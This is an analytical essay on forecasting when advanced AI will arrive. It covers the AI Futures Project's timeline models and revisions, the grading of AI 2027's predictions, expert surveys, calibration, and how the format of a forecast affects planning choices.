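- **Numeral:** 12
- **Unit:** hours of skilled human work, at 50% success on METR's tasks
- **Spread:** 5 to 66 hours
- **Assessment:** probably too high, since most of METR's alternative calculations lowered it
- **Pedigree:** 8 out of 16

The pedigree score comes from four illustrative grades.

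| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does it measure what the model needs? | 2 | The tasks are real software work, but tidier than most jobs |
| How much direct evidence is there? | 2 | METR ran over a thousand attempts, but timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks |
| Is the method sound? | 3 | METR publishes it and has tested alternatives |
| Has anyone checked it independently? | 1 | OpenAI's internal tasks suggest a shorter horizon, but for different work |

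Another grader might change any of these scores by a point, so it is better to have several people grade the inputs and publish their reasons. The scores are still useful for comparing inputs. One forecaster put the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need at ten years. That input might get 2 out of 16, because no AI system has come close to such a horizon, no task in METR's suite is long enough to test it, and people disagree about what it would mean.

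In a table of parameters, "12 hours" and "10 years" look equally reliable. Combining the grades with a sensitivity analysis shows which inputs most need attention. The required horizon has a poor pedigree and can move the date by more than a year and a half, so better evidence about it would help more than a more precise starting value. A forecaster still has to judge how much to widen her range, because a score of 2 out of 16 doesn't convert into a number of months or years.

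## Adjusting a model's output and scoring it later

An all-things-considered forecast is the date a forecaster gives after deciding how much to trust her model and allowing for what it leaves out. When the AI Futures Project released its new model in December 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo each published the model's output next to their own forecast and explained what they had changed.

### What the modellers changed

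With Lifland's parameters, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but his own median was mid-2032. He moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085 and put the 10th percentile in mid-2027, so his 80% interval was almost 58 years wide.

He adjusted the result mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. The *AI 2027* timelines model had given December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he had stated 2030 because he suspected the model had faults. It did have faults, and he was glad he had allowed for them. He made a smaller allowance this time because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly. He also expected shortages of training data to cause some delay, which the model can't show because it is built so that data improve in step with algorithms.

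He adjusted the model's dates in both directions. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), his median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's, but his median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was about a year and a half earlier. He also raised the probability that superintelligence would follow within three years of the Automated Coder from the model's 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy.

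Kokotajlo intuitively expected events to unfold much as in *AI 2027*, but a year or two later. The model's forecast differed, and he thought his intuition was probably wrong. He kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides, giving about a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no artificial general intelligence by 2050.

Some of his reasons pointed to later dates. He was nervous about relying so heavily on METR's trend, and he suspected that its recent speedup came from a kind of training that companies could not keep expanding at the same rate. But his intuitions about AI had served him well for a decade, and he had private information that pointed to earlier dates. He planned to revisit the question within three months and expected to move his dates earlier when he did.

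A forecaster who expects to change her forecast in a known direction should usually start changing it now. If she gives a 40% chance of an Automated Coder by 2029, and expects next month's news to raise this to 45% on average, her probability today should be 45%. Kokotajlo did not know how large his change would be, which is a reason to adjust cautiously but not to wait.

### Correction or prior opinion?

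Lifland thought his first adjustment had turned out well, because 2030 looked more accurate to him than December 2028. But his evidence was the project's newer model, so he was comparing one of his forecasts with another. A few months later, he moved his dates earlier by well over a year.

Unknown mistakes are a better reason to widen a forecast's range than to move its median, because a mistake can make a date too early or too late. The *AI 2027* model's known faults mostly made its date too early, but Cotra's and Davidson's models gave dates that now look much too late, so someone who learned from those two would move the date earlier. A forecaster also can't tell from the possibility of an unknown mistake whether to add six months or five years, so her earlier opinion can easily settle the amount. The allowance for data shortages is easier to defend, since another modeller could add data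 to the equations and see how far the date moves.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, include an adjustment that readers can examine more easily. With Halstead's parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. A forecaster can make the same kind of cut by mixing the model with an alternative:

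P = w × P(model) + (1 − w) × P(alternative)

where w is her trust in the model. Halstead's cuts are what she would get with w = 0.75 and an alternative that gives 30% by 2030 and 50% by 2035, since 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%, and 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%. He did not say that he calculated them this way. But stating an adjustment in this form lets a critic argue separately about how likely the model is to be wrong and what would happen if it were.

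Publishing both dates doesn't show readers how much opinion went into the parameters. Lifland and Kokotajlo use the same equations and read the same evidence, yet at the end of 2025 their medians for the Automated Coder were more than two years apart. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog found it odd that they still published separate forecasts and asked whether they were mostly failing to persuade each other. Some of the differences predate any model. Lifland's median for artificial general intelligence fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2035 in mid-2024, and he attributes the last part of that fall at least partly to spending time around people who expected it sooner.

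### The revisions of 2026

In January several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. Lifland and colleagues explain that the articles wrongly compared the old most likely year, 2027, with the new model's output using Lifland's parameters. Kokotajlo's own median for artificial general intelligence moved less, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026.

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 (the December post had given mid-2032) to mid-2030. The update switched to METR's newer task suite and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5.

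Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold for an Automated Coder from a time horizon of three years at 80% success to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The doubling formula gives a rough idea of how much each change mattered. From a horizon of 1.2 hours, three working years (6,000 hours) are 12.3 doublings away, which takes 68 months at the old pace and 49 at the new one. Lowering the threshold to one year removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace. The full model allows doublings to get quicker, so its numbers will differ, but on this calculation the faster pace accounts for about three-quarters of the total change. Lifland's date moved at least as far without the lower threshold, which also suggests that the threshold was not the main cause.

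New evidence prompted both changes, but the lower threshold was a judgement about what the evidence meant. If a forecaster shortens the doubling time because a new system scored well, and then lowers the threshold because the same system impressed her, she may be counting some of the evidence twice.

In August the dates moved only slightly earlier, but the modellers added two new ways of finding them. The one they prefer uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

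wait = T × log2((target − 1) / (today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time T of five months. These imply log2(19), or about 4.2, doublings, which would take 21 months and put the Automated Coder in spring 2028.

This method avoids guessing what horizon an Automated Coder needs, but nobody knows today's uplift well. Kokotajlo considers 1.04 something like a lower bound, and Anthropic's staff reported about 4. With his other two numbers unchanged, the wait is 44 months starting from 1.04 and 13 months starting from 4. The doubling time is also doubtful. It comes partly from surveys at Anthropic in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the 1.25 was the median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4 was a geometric mean from a later survey.

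The other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue as AI ability grows. Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons gave him nearly the same date "independently", and became slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence for that date, since the methods use different measurements. But he guessed the important parameters for all three, and they relied on the same model's projections of computing power and of AI's effect on research. An error in those projections would move all three dates together. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, though Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results first.

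The modellers also decided that, from the August forecasts on, their dates would assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Their earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, but the modellers had not thought much about it, and some of them had assumed the opposite. This clarification may therefore explain a small part of any difference between the April and August dates. As of late November, the AI Futures Project had not published another timelines update.

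### Comparison with other methods

A forecaster can check a model against methods that don't share its equations. The simplest is to extend AI revenue until it makes up most of the world economy. In late 2025 the leading companies earned about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. Reaching $100 trillion requires 5,000-fold growth, which takes

ln(5,000) / ln(4.1) ≈ 6.0 years

and gives the end of 2031. If revenue only tripled each year, the date would be late 2033, and if it doubled, early 2038. Every earlier technology industry that grew this fast eventually levelled off, so Lifland and Kokotajlo give this method some weight but trust it less than their model.

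Surveys of experts give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a panel of AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with excellent records on forecasting questions). In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Someone who held both of the median expert's views would give only a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) that it arrives by 2050, so her overall median would be later than 2050.

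The institute also said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to expect faster gains on benchmarks than the panel does, but it doesn't show how far to move the 2050 estimate. Experts can be too pessimistic about benchmark scores and still be right that high scores won't soon lead to AI that can do every office job.

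Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzed forecasts from a survey of 421 people, most of them early in AI careers. It compared those who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups predicted 2025 benchmark scores about equally well. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. One year's benchmarks were therefore little help in deciding which group was right about the long-term date.

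Comparing medians also hides a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that in the panel's earlier surveys, experts' uncertainty about their own answers and the disagreement between experts each accounted for about half the variation. If the answers are roughly bell-shaped, a typical expert's range would be about 30% narrower than the whole panel's, since √0.5 is about 0.71.

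Differing definitions also make forecasts harder to compare. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the two main questions about general AI, which define it differently, had median dates four years apart in July 2026.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lose its programmers than its AI | Mid-2030 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About mid-2033 |
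| Revenue trend, late 2025 | AI companies earn $100 trillion a year | End of 2031 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

Lifland's 2030 date is for automating programming, a much narrower achievement than the panel's 2050 milestone, so comparing the two would be misleading. His 2033 date, for AI that matches top experts, is a fairer comparison. That standard is in some ways harder than the panel's, yet his date is about 17 years earlier, so most of the gap probably reflects real disagreement about AI.

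The wording of a question can also lead people to misinterpret the results of a single survey. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after critics, including titotal, found that it had misinterpreted a question about how the panel would later judge events, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. A forecast that 30% of a panel will choose an answer does not mean that the answer has a 30% chance of being right.

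### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario contained enough dated numbers to check against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, concluded that progress on quantitative measures was at roughly 65% of the pace in the story. What took 65 days in the story was therefore taking about 100 days in reality. The 65% figure is not the share of predictions that came true.

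In the story, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. Allowing for that moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65% depends on how they averaged the results. They grouped the predictions by subject and averaged the groups, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave a higher mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. They prefer grouping because they consider AI's abilities a better guide to progress than its computing power. That is reasonable, but the choice affects the forecast. At 84%, the events of early 2027 would happen around May 2027, and at 58%,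 almost a year later.

Some individual grades were just as sensitive. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a simulated run in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but only 0.66 times the pace of the misdrawn curve that Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared. The estimated speedup of AI research was behind schedule mainly because the AI Futures Project had revised its estimate of the starting point. It told a reader that METR's study, which found that AI tools slowed programmers down, had come out after *AI 2027*, and that its estimate for late 2025 was now about what it had originally assumed for early 2025.

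OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, the authors had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. They judged most of the story's qualitative predictions to be on pace, but admitted that some described things that were already true at publication, which can't count as successful forecasts. They had also imagined a leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was two months at most.

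By August they put the pace at 70–90% of the story's. Some of that rise came from dropping the predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025, which included the large miss on SWE-bench Verified. They also recorded new misses. In the story, China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 and makes computing power a national priority, and they saw no sign that it had. They calculated that at 75% of the story's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo moved his median one month earlier in response. The calculation assumes that the rest of the story happens in the same order and at the same relative speed. Progress in 2025 and early 2026 tests the story's slow beginning, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI will speed up its own development as sharply as the story describes.

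### What a track record can show

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 such predictions and reduced each to a single date. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed a similar pattern. This suggests that expertise had made little difference, though it doesn't prove that the later predictions were wrong.

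Armstrong and Sotala blame the task more than the experts for poor AI predictions. People develop good judgement when they quickly learn whether they were right, but somebody who predicts AI in 20 years has to wait that long to find out. Armstrong and Sotala recommend breaking the problem into parts and making interim predictions. They also cite research in which simple models often did better than the experts whose criteria they used. That research is an argument for building growth models, though it comes from fields where researchers could check the answers.

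Interim predictions can show whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, but only if she gives probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. How good that 48% hit rate is depends on how likely the events seemed beforehand.

The 2025 survey did ask for ranges. On average across seven questions, about 77% of people's 80% intervals contained the true value, close to the 80% expected from good calibration. But the figure varied from question to question. It was 87% for SWE-bench Verified and only 58% for the combined revenue of three AI companies, which reached $30.4 billion when the median forecast was $16 billion. However many people answered, there were only seven outcomes, and they were connected, since five were benchmark scores that a single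 new system can raise together.

Suppose a forecaster gives ten 80% intervals, but her intervals contain the truth only half the time. If the outcomes are independent, she has a 5% chance of getting eight or more right, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated forecaster. Getting eight or more right would be good evidence that she is calibrated. But if all ten outcomes depend on whether AI progress is fast that year, she gets them either all right or all wrong. She gets a perfect score half the time, and the calibrated forecaster gets one 80% of the time, so a perfect score is only weak evidence that she is calibrated.

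Most cases lie between these extremes. If every pair of n outcomes has the same correlation ρ, their average is about as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent outcomes. For 15 predictions with a correlation of 0.5, this is 15/8, or fewer than two. The true correlation between the *AI 2027* predictions is unknown, but with seven about computing power, the 15 grades clearly amount to far fewer than 15 separate tests.

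Predictions are more informative when people with different views expect different results. If someone who expects automated coding by 2028 gives a benchmark result an 80% chance, and someone who expects it in 2045 gives it 70%, seeing that result barely favours either view. If they give it 60% and 10%, it favours the first view by six to one. Controlled measurements of coding uplift could provide tests like this, because forecasts of early dates rely on a large and growing speedup. Before 2026 began, Kokotajlo said that fourfold revenue growth that year would be evidence for earlier dates and twofold growth evidence for later ones, which made it harder for him to reinterpret the result afterwards. METR, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, took this further in a small pilot survey, *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), which asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters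 what they would expect to follow under several hypothetical conditions.

Good tests also need measurable outcomes. A central run of the *AI 2027* model reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, while a run of the newer model set to the same pace reaches about a year. METR should be able to tell these two results apart easily if it has enough long tasks. Predictions about shorter tasks are easier to check. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that by early 2027 AI will succeed more often than not at tasks inside an AI company that take a skilled engineer a full working day. OpenAI's agents still failed most internal tasks of about that length in October 2026, so the prediction could turn out either right or wrong.

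Even good data may not narrow a forecast. The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of results should reduce its uncertainty on average, but that signs of slower progress could increase it by spreading the possible dates over more years. Since August, its forecasts have also assumed that nobody slows AI down, though the project has published proposals for slowing it. If governments adopt those proposals and the Automated Coder arrives in 2033, the date alone won't show whether a forecast of 2028 was wrong.

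## Whether to publish a date at all

titotal ended the critique of *AI 2027* without offering another date. titotal held a few firm beliefs about AI, but thought that turning them into yearly forecasts would make people overconfident and leave them unprepared when events took a stranger course. The advice was to choose plans that survive extreme uncertainty about AI, and to avoid actions that could do serious damage if the forecast behind them was badly wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo think a flawed model is still worth publishing, because other people can then find its flaws. titotal has no objection to rough models as an intellectual exercise, so the disagreement is about what happens when a date from one reaches people who will plan around it.

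### A good forecast of the wrong quantity

An older objection applies even to a modeller who makes no mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, raised it in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), where he imagines arguing with Moravec in 1988. Moravec had estimated that the human brain performs about 10^13 operations a second and that supercomputers would match it by 2010. They did so in 2008, so he had forecast computing power well, but his forecast of AI was still wrong.

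Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building a mind, and how much computing power they would need at that level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph only for the first. The imaginary Moravec replies that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would move his date by only about seven years. This is true of the numbers in his calculation, but no graph of computer speeds could have ruled out that researchers in 2010 would know so little that they needed a million times as much computing power as he assumed. At the same pace of growth, that would add 21 years.

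Yudkowsky also offers a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the Earth would be destroyed without knowing today's minimum. A forecaster who knows how fast time horizons double, but not what horizon an AI needs to replace programmers, has a milder version of this problem. Lifland's and Jurkovic's thresholds differed 80-fold, but if horizons double every four months, AI would cross that gap in only about two years. When growth is this fast, even a very poor guess about the threshold changes the predicted date fairly little, as long as the horizon is the right thing to measure. If replacing programmers also requires some ability that METR's tasks never test, the delay could be any length.

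Yudkowsky's main target was Cotra's report, and later evidence partly supports both sides. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with predicting the AI boom and says that most of the assumptions people challenged have held up. Computing power was clearly relevant. Publishing the estimate of algorithmic progress also allowed critics to identify it as the main source of the error. But none of this would have helped anyone who spent the early 2020s planning for 2052.

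Yudkowsky expected AI sooner, which now looks like the better judgement, but he gave critics much less to examine. *Biological Anchors*, a blog post about the dispute, says he offered few numbers, though it mentions that he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously. He doesn't reject all numbers, and in the dialogue he recommends that someone who can't find a sharper model put a probability distribution on their own ignorance.

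### The argument over climate models

One critic who had experimented with the *AI 2027* code compared its accelerating curve to a climate model in which the effect of carbon suddenly heads towards infinity in 2028. Lifland replied that climate forecasts can rely on data much more than AI forecasts can, but that he believed climate researchers still disagree about parameters on qualitative grounds. Economists have argued about such parameters for years.

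Climate economists use models that combine the climate with the economy to estimate the social cost of carbon, the dollar value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2013 Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued that these models were close to useless for policy. He said that modellers had largely invented the equation that turns warming into economic losses, and that they had to choose a discount rate, which converts future costs to present values. $100 of damage a century from now counts as $5.20 today at a rate of 3% a year, but only 76 cents at 5%. More climate data won't settle which rate is right, because the choice is partly ethical. Pindyck thought the models made this guesswork look like knowledge, and he preferred to ask experts directly how likely a catastrophe was.

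Other climate economists, including Gilbert Metcalf, James Stock and John Weyant, defended the models while agreeing that they needed improvement. The practical case for the models is strong, because a regulator comparing the costs and benefits of a new rule has to put some value on each tonne of carbon, and leaving carbon out values it at zero. The American government made the models' weakness visible by publishing several values, which in 2010 were about $5, $21 and $35 a tonne, depending on the discount rate.

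This defence is weaker for AI dates, because few decisions require a single year as an input. A government preparing for automated research can work with the chance that it arrives within three years and the chance that it takes more than ten. Pindyck's alternative doesn't work well for AI either, because experts disagree by decades and many of the parameters in AI growth models are already expert guesses.

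Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, set a standard that falls between the two sides. "Model-land" is the world in which a model's assumptions are true. They argue that decisions are more robust when based on estimates of real-world quantities, with the uncertainty stated openly, than when based on results that are optimal only inside an imperfect model. If today's models aren't good enough for a particular question, the modeller should explain why. The single curve that Alexander and Kokotajlo shared would fail this standard. The mid-2032 date for the Automated Coder that Lifland gave as his own view in December 2025 was better by this standard than his model's late 2030, because he had at least tried to allow for what the equations left out.

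### Would anyone improve an unpublished model?

Lifland argued that forecasting AI matters, and that a forecast covering all the important factors has to include intuitive guesses. He argued that publishing a model built on such guesses makes the reasoning easier to see than a vague justification would, and gives other people something to improve.

Much of what happened after *AI 2027* supports him. If the team hadn't written down its argument about release delays, titotal could not have shown that it pointed the wrong way. titotal had planned to ignore the forecast and wait for it to fail, and examined the code only because the project kept spreading. Without a striking date, the model might not have been examined as thoroughly.

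The critic who made the climate comparison also accepted publishing models, but objected that the assumptions that largely fixed the answer were in appendices. They should have come first, along with tests of what happened if they changed. Lifland agreed that this would be better in an ideal world, but said it would have taken a lot longer and guessed that the team would have reached similar conclusions about how plausible 2027 was. His guess was probably too optimistic, because with median parameters, the more careful model of December 2025 moved the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. The team could have released the equations first and a date a few months later, though a warning about 2027 loses value with each month of delay.

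Another participant in the discussion objected that an intuition is only as reliable as whatever trained it, and nobody has had repeated feedback on forecasts of superintelligence. The participant would still rule out some dates, such as a median of 2060, but argued that a forecaster who wavers between 40 and 50 for some quantity, and can't say why one is better, should report the whole range as her central estimate. Somebody replied that she then couldn't state a median at all. That is a real drawback, but it does keep her from inventing a median.

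A writer who works on AI governance accepted titotal's technical criticisms but rejected the conclusion. The writer argued that people who ignore AI forecasts also rely on a forecast, often an unstated one such as "staying in my current job is usually right". The writer also doubted that robust plans exist in this field. Someone who expects powerful AI in a few years might join a state government now, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise, and one person can't easily do both.

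### What rounding costs

Forecasters who worry about false precision could replace "a 63% chance" with "likely". Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured how much accuracy forecasts about world politics lose when they are rounded this way. They used data from a forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In it, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

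The researchers scored each forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, so a 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. They then rounded every forecast to the middle of a bin and scored it again. With two bins, for example, every forecast above 50% becomes 75%. The table shows how much worse the average score became.

| Bins | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
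|---|---|---|
| Seven equal bins | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three ("low", "medium", "high") | 12% | 236% |
| Two ("likely", "unlikely") | 31% | 562% |

The 1.9% could be due to chance. A few questions inflate the average losses for superforecasters, whose median losses were 10%, 55% and 142%. Their original errors were also so small that a little rounding changed them by a large percentage. Still, rounding consistently discarded information, especially from the best forecasters' estimates. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real" but that using too few categories made these forecasts less accurate.

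The result doesn't justify unlimited detail. The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability, or steps of nine percentage points, which is too coarse to separate 63% from 64%. For the full group, rounding forecasts below about 14% or above 86% made the average score worse but the typical score slightly better.

People made these forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and Friedman and colleagues say their data can't show what happens over several years. They also rounded probabilities rather than dates, so the result doesn't bear directly on whether to write "March 2029" or "2029".

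The result isn't irrelevant just because superhuman AI would arrive only once. As Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note, some people argue that every event is unique in some way, depending on what you compare it with. A more serious problem is that forecasters can't practise on repeated arrivals of an Automated Coder. In the tournament, an hour of training helped people make finer distinctions, and those who answered more questions also did better, although part of that second effect was statistical.

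Rounding matters more when a forecaster is accurate. Suppose her probabilities are typically 3 percentage points away from the best anyone could have given. Rounding to the nearest 10 adds a typical error of 10/√12, or 2.9 points, which almost doubles her average squared error. If she is typically 20 points away, the same rounding increases it by only 2%. Forecasts about AI in the 2030s may well be 20 points away, so a forecaster loses little by saying 60% instead of 63%, though she could still lose a lot by saying only "likely".

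### Two plans and three periods

How much precision a forecast needs also depends on the decision. Suppose a foundation is choosing between two plans to prepare for automated AI research. The quick plan pays for an emergency team that can start within a year. The slow plan trains inspectors and sets up an agency, which will take until the early 2030s. The table gives invented scores for how much good each plan would do, depending on when automation arrives.

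| Plan | Before 2030 | 2030 to 2035 | After 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Slow | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Half the money on each | 5 | 5.5 | 6 |

If p1, p2 and p3 are the probabilities of the three periods, the quick plan has the higher expected score when

10 × p1 > p2 + 8 × p3

The next table applies this to four forecasts, assuming that any year from 2030 to 2035 is as likely as any other.

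| Chance of each period | Median | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 20% | Mid-2031 | **6.4** | 4.4 |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | Mid-2034 | 4.8 | **6.4** |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | Start of 2033 | 5.4 | **5.6** |
| 40%, 20%, 40% | Start of 2033 | **5.8** | 5.2 |

The first two forecasts have medians three years apart and favour different plans. The last two also favour different plans, although their medians are the same. A three-year difference in the median can also leave the better plan unchanged. If the chances are 30%, 40% and 30%, the median could be mid-2031 or mid-2034, depending on whether the middle 40% falls mostly in the early years or the late ones. In both cases the quick plan scores 5.6 and the slow plan 5.4.

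The philosopher Toby Ord argues that because experts disagree so much, people should hold "broad timelines" and plan for both early and late arrivals. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. The example supports his case against planning for a single year. But two broad forecasts can still lead to different plans, as in the second and fourth rows, so the foundation also needs a fairly good estimate of the chance of an early arrival.

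Ord's example is writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving first, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. It is therefore better than a quick project if it would do more than 1.25 times (1/0.8) as much good when it comes out in time. A commenter on his essay gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years, which raises the required ratio to 2. (The milestones differ, but either could make the book too late.) Ord and the commenter should both want him to write the book if it would do three times as much good. At one and a half times as much, they should disagree, and a better forecast would be worth having.

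The leader of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced AI, goes further. She thinks most updates to AI timelines are irrelevant to anyone with a strong plan, and she has seen people drop projects that might have peaked in 2029 to look for faster, worse ones. She is right about small updates. Few plans should change because Kokotajlo moves his median by a month. Choosing a plan that scores highest in every column requires no forecast, and when two plans are nearly tied, choosing the wrong one makes little difference. With chances of 30%, 40% and 30%, the mistake loses 0.2 points out of 5.6.

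Larger disagreements matter more. If the foundation believes the first forecast in the table when the second is correct, it loses a quarter of what it could have achieved. Lifland's forecast and the expert panel's are much further apart than those two. Participants in the public debate are too precise about months and still haven't agreed on which decade to plan for.

The half-and-half plan tests titotal's advice. It never scores below 5, and with chances of 30%, 40% and 30% it averages 5.5, almost as much as the quick plan. But if the first forecast is right, it scores a full point less than the quick plan. These scores also depend on half the money doing half the good, and half an agency may achieve nothing. A foundation can often split its budget, so titotal's advice suits it well. The governance writer's doubts apply more to a graduate who can take only one job.

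### One year, a range, a distribution or a set of conditions

Suppose a modeller wants to tell this foundation about the 30%, 40%, 30% forecast, which she got by combining two cases. She gives a 60% chance that current trends continue, in which case the three periods have chances of 50%, 40% and 10%. She gives a 40% chance that progress slows, in which case the chances are 0%, 40% and 60%. She could report this in several ways.

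| Format | Example | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | "2033" | A central date that is easy to remember | The chance of an early or late arrival |
| Range | "80% between 2028 and 2045" | How uncertain she is | Which part of the range is most likely |
| Distribution | "30% before 2030, 40% from 2030 to 2035, 30% later" | The numbers needed to compare plans | Why she believes them |
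| Conditions | "50% before 2030 if trends continue, almost no chance if they slow" | Her reasons, and what to watch for | The overall chance, unless she also gives the 60% and 40% |

The foundation can't choose between its plans with only the year or the range. It can with the distribution, which gives them expected scores of 5.6 and 5.4. Although these scores are close, the choice matters a great deal. If trends continue, the quick plan scores 7.2 and the slow plan 3.4. If progress slows, they score 3.2 and 8.4. If the foundation could find out which case it was in before spending the money, its expected score would rise from 5.6 to 7.7. It might therefore pay for better measurements first, as long as the delay doesn't ruin the quick plan.

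A distribution can contain false precision too. Suppose the modeller has no grounds for choosing between 25% and 35% as the chance of arrival before 2030. If the remaining probability is split equally between the later periods, the quick plan is better above 31% and the slow plan is better below it. Reporting "25% to 35%" shows the foundation that the forecast is too imprecise to settle the choice, while reporting 30% would favour the slow plan and hide that uncertainty.

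Experiments suggest that forecasters lose little trust by stating a range, but few readers will study four numbers and two conditions. Ord shortened a forecast by Kokotajlo without losing the parts that matter. Its median was about four years away, and Ord thinks almost everyone would take "four years" to mean between three and five. Kokotajlo had given a 10% chance of arrival within one year and another 10% of more than 25. Ord instead divided the forecast by American presidential terms: 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Officials can use those figures directly because governments plan in the same periods.

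For an audience that doesn't want numbers, Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. This wording is honest and easy to repeat. But "can't rule out" covers both a 5% chance and a 35% chance, and the foundation would choose the slow plan at 5% and the quick plan at 35%.
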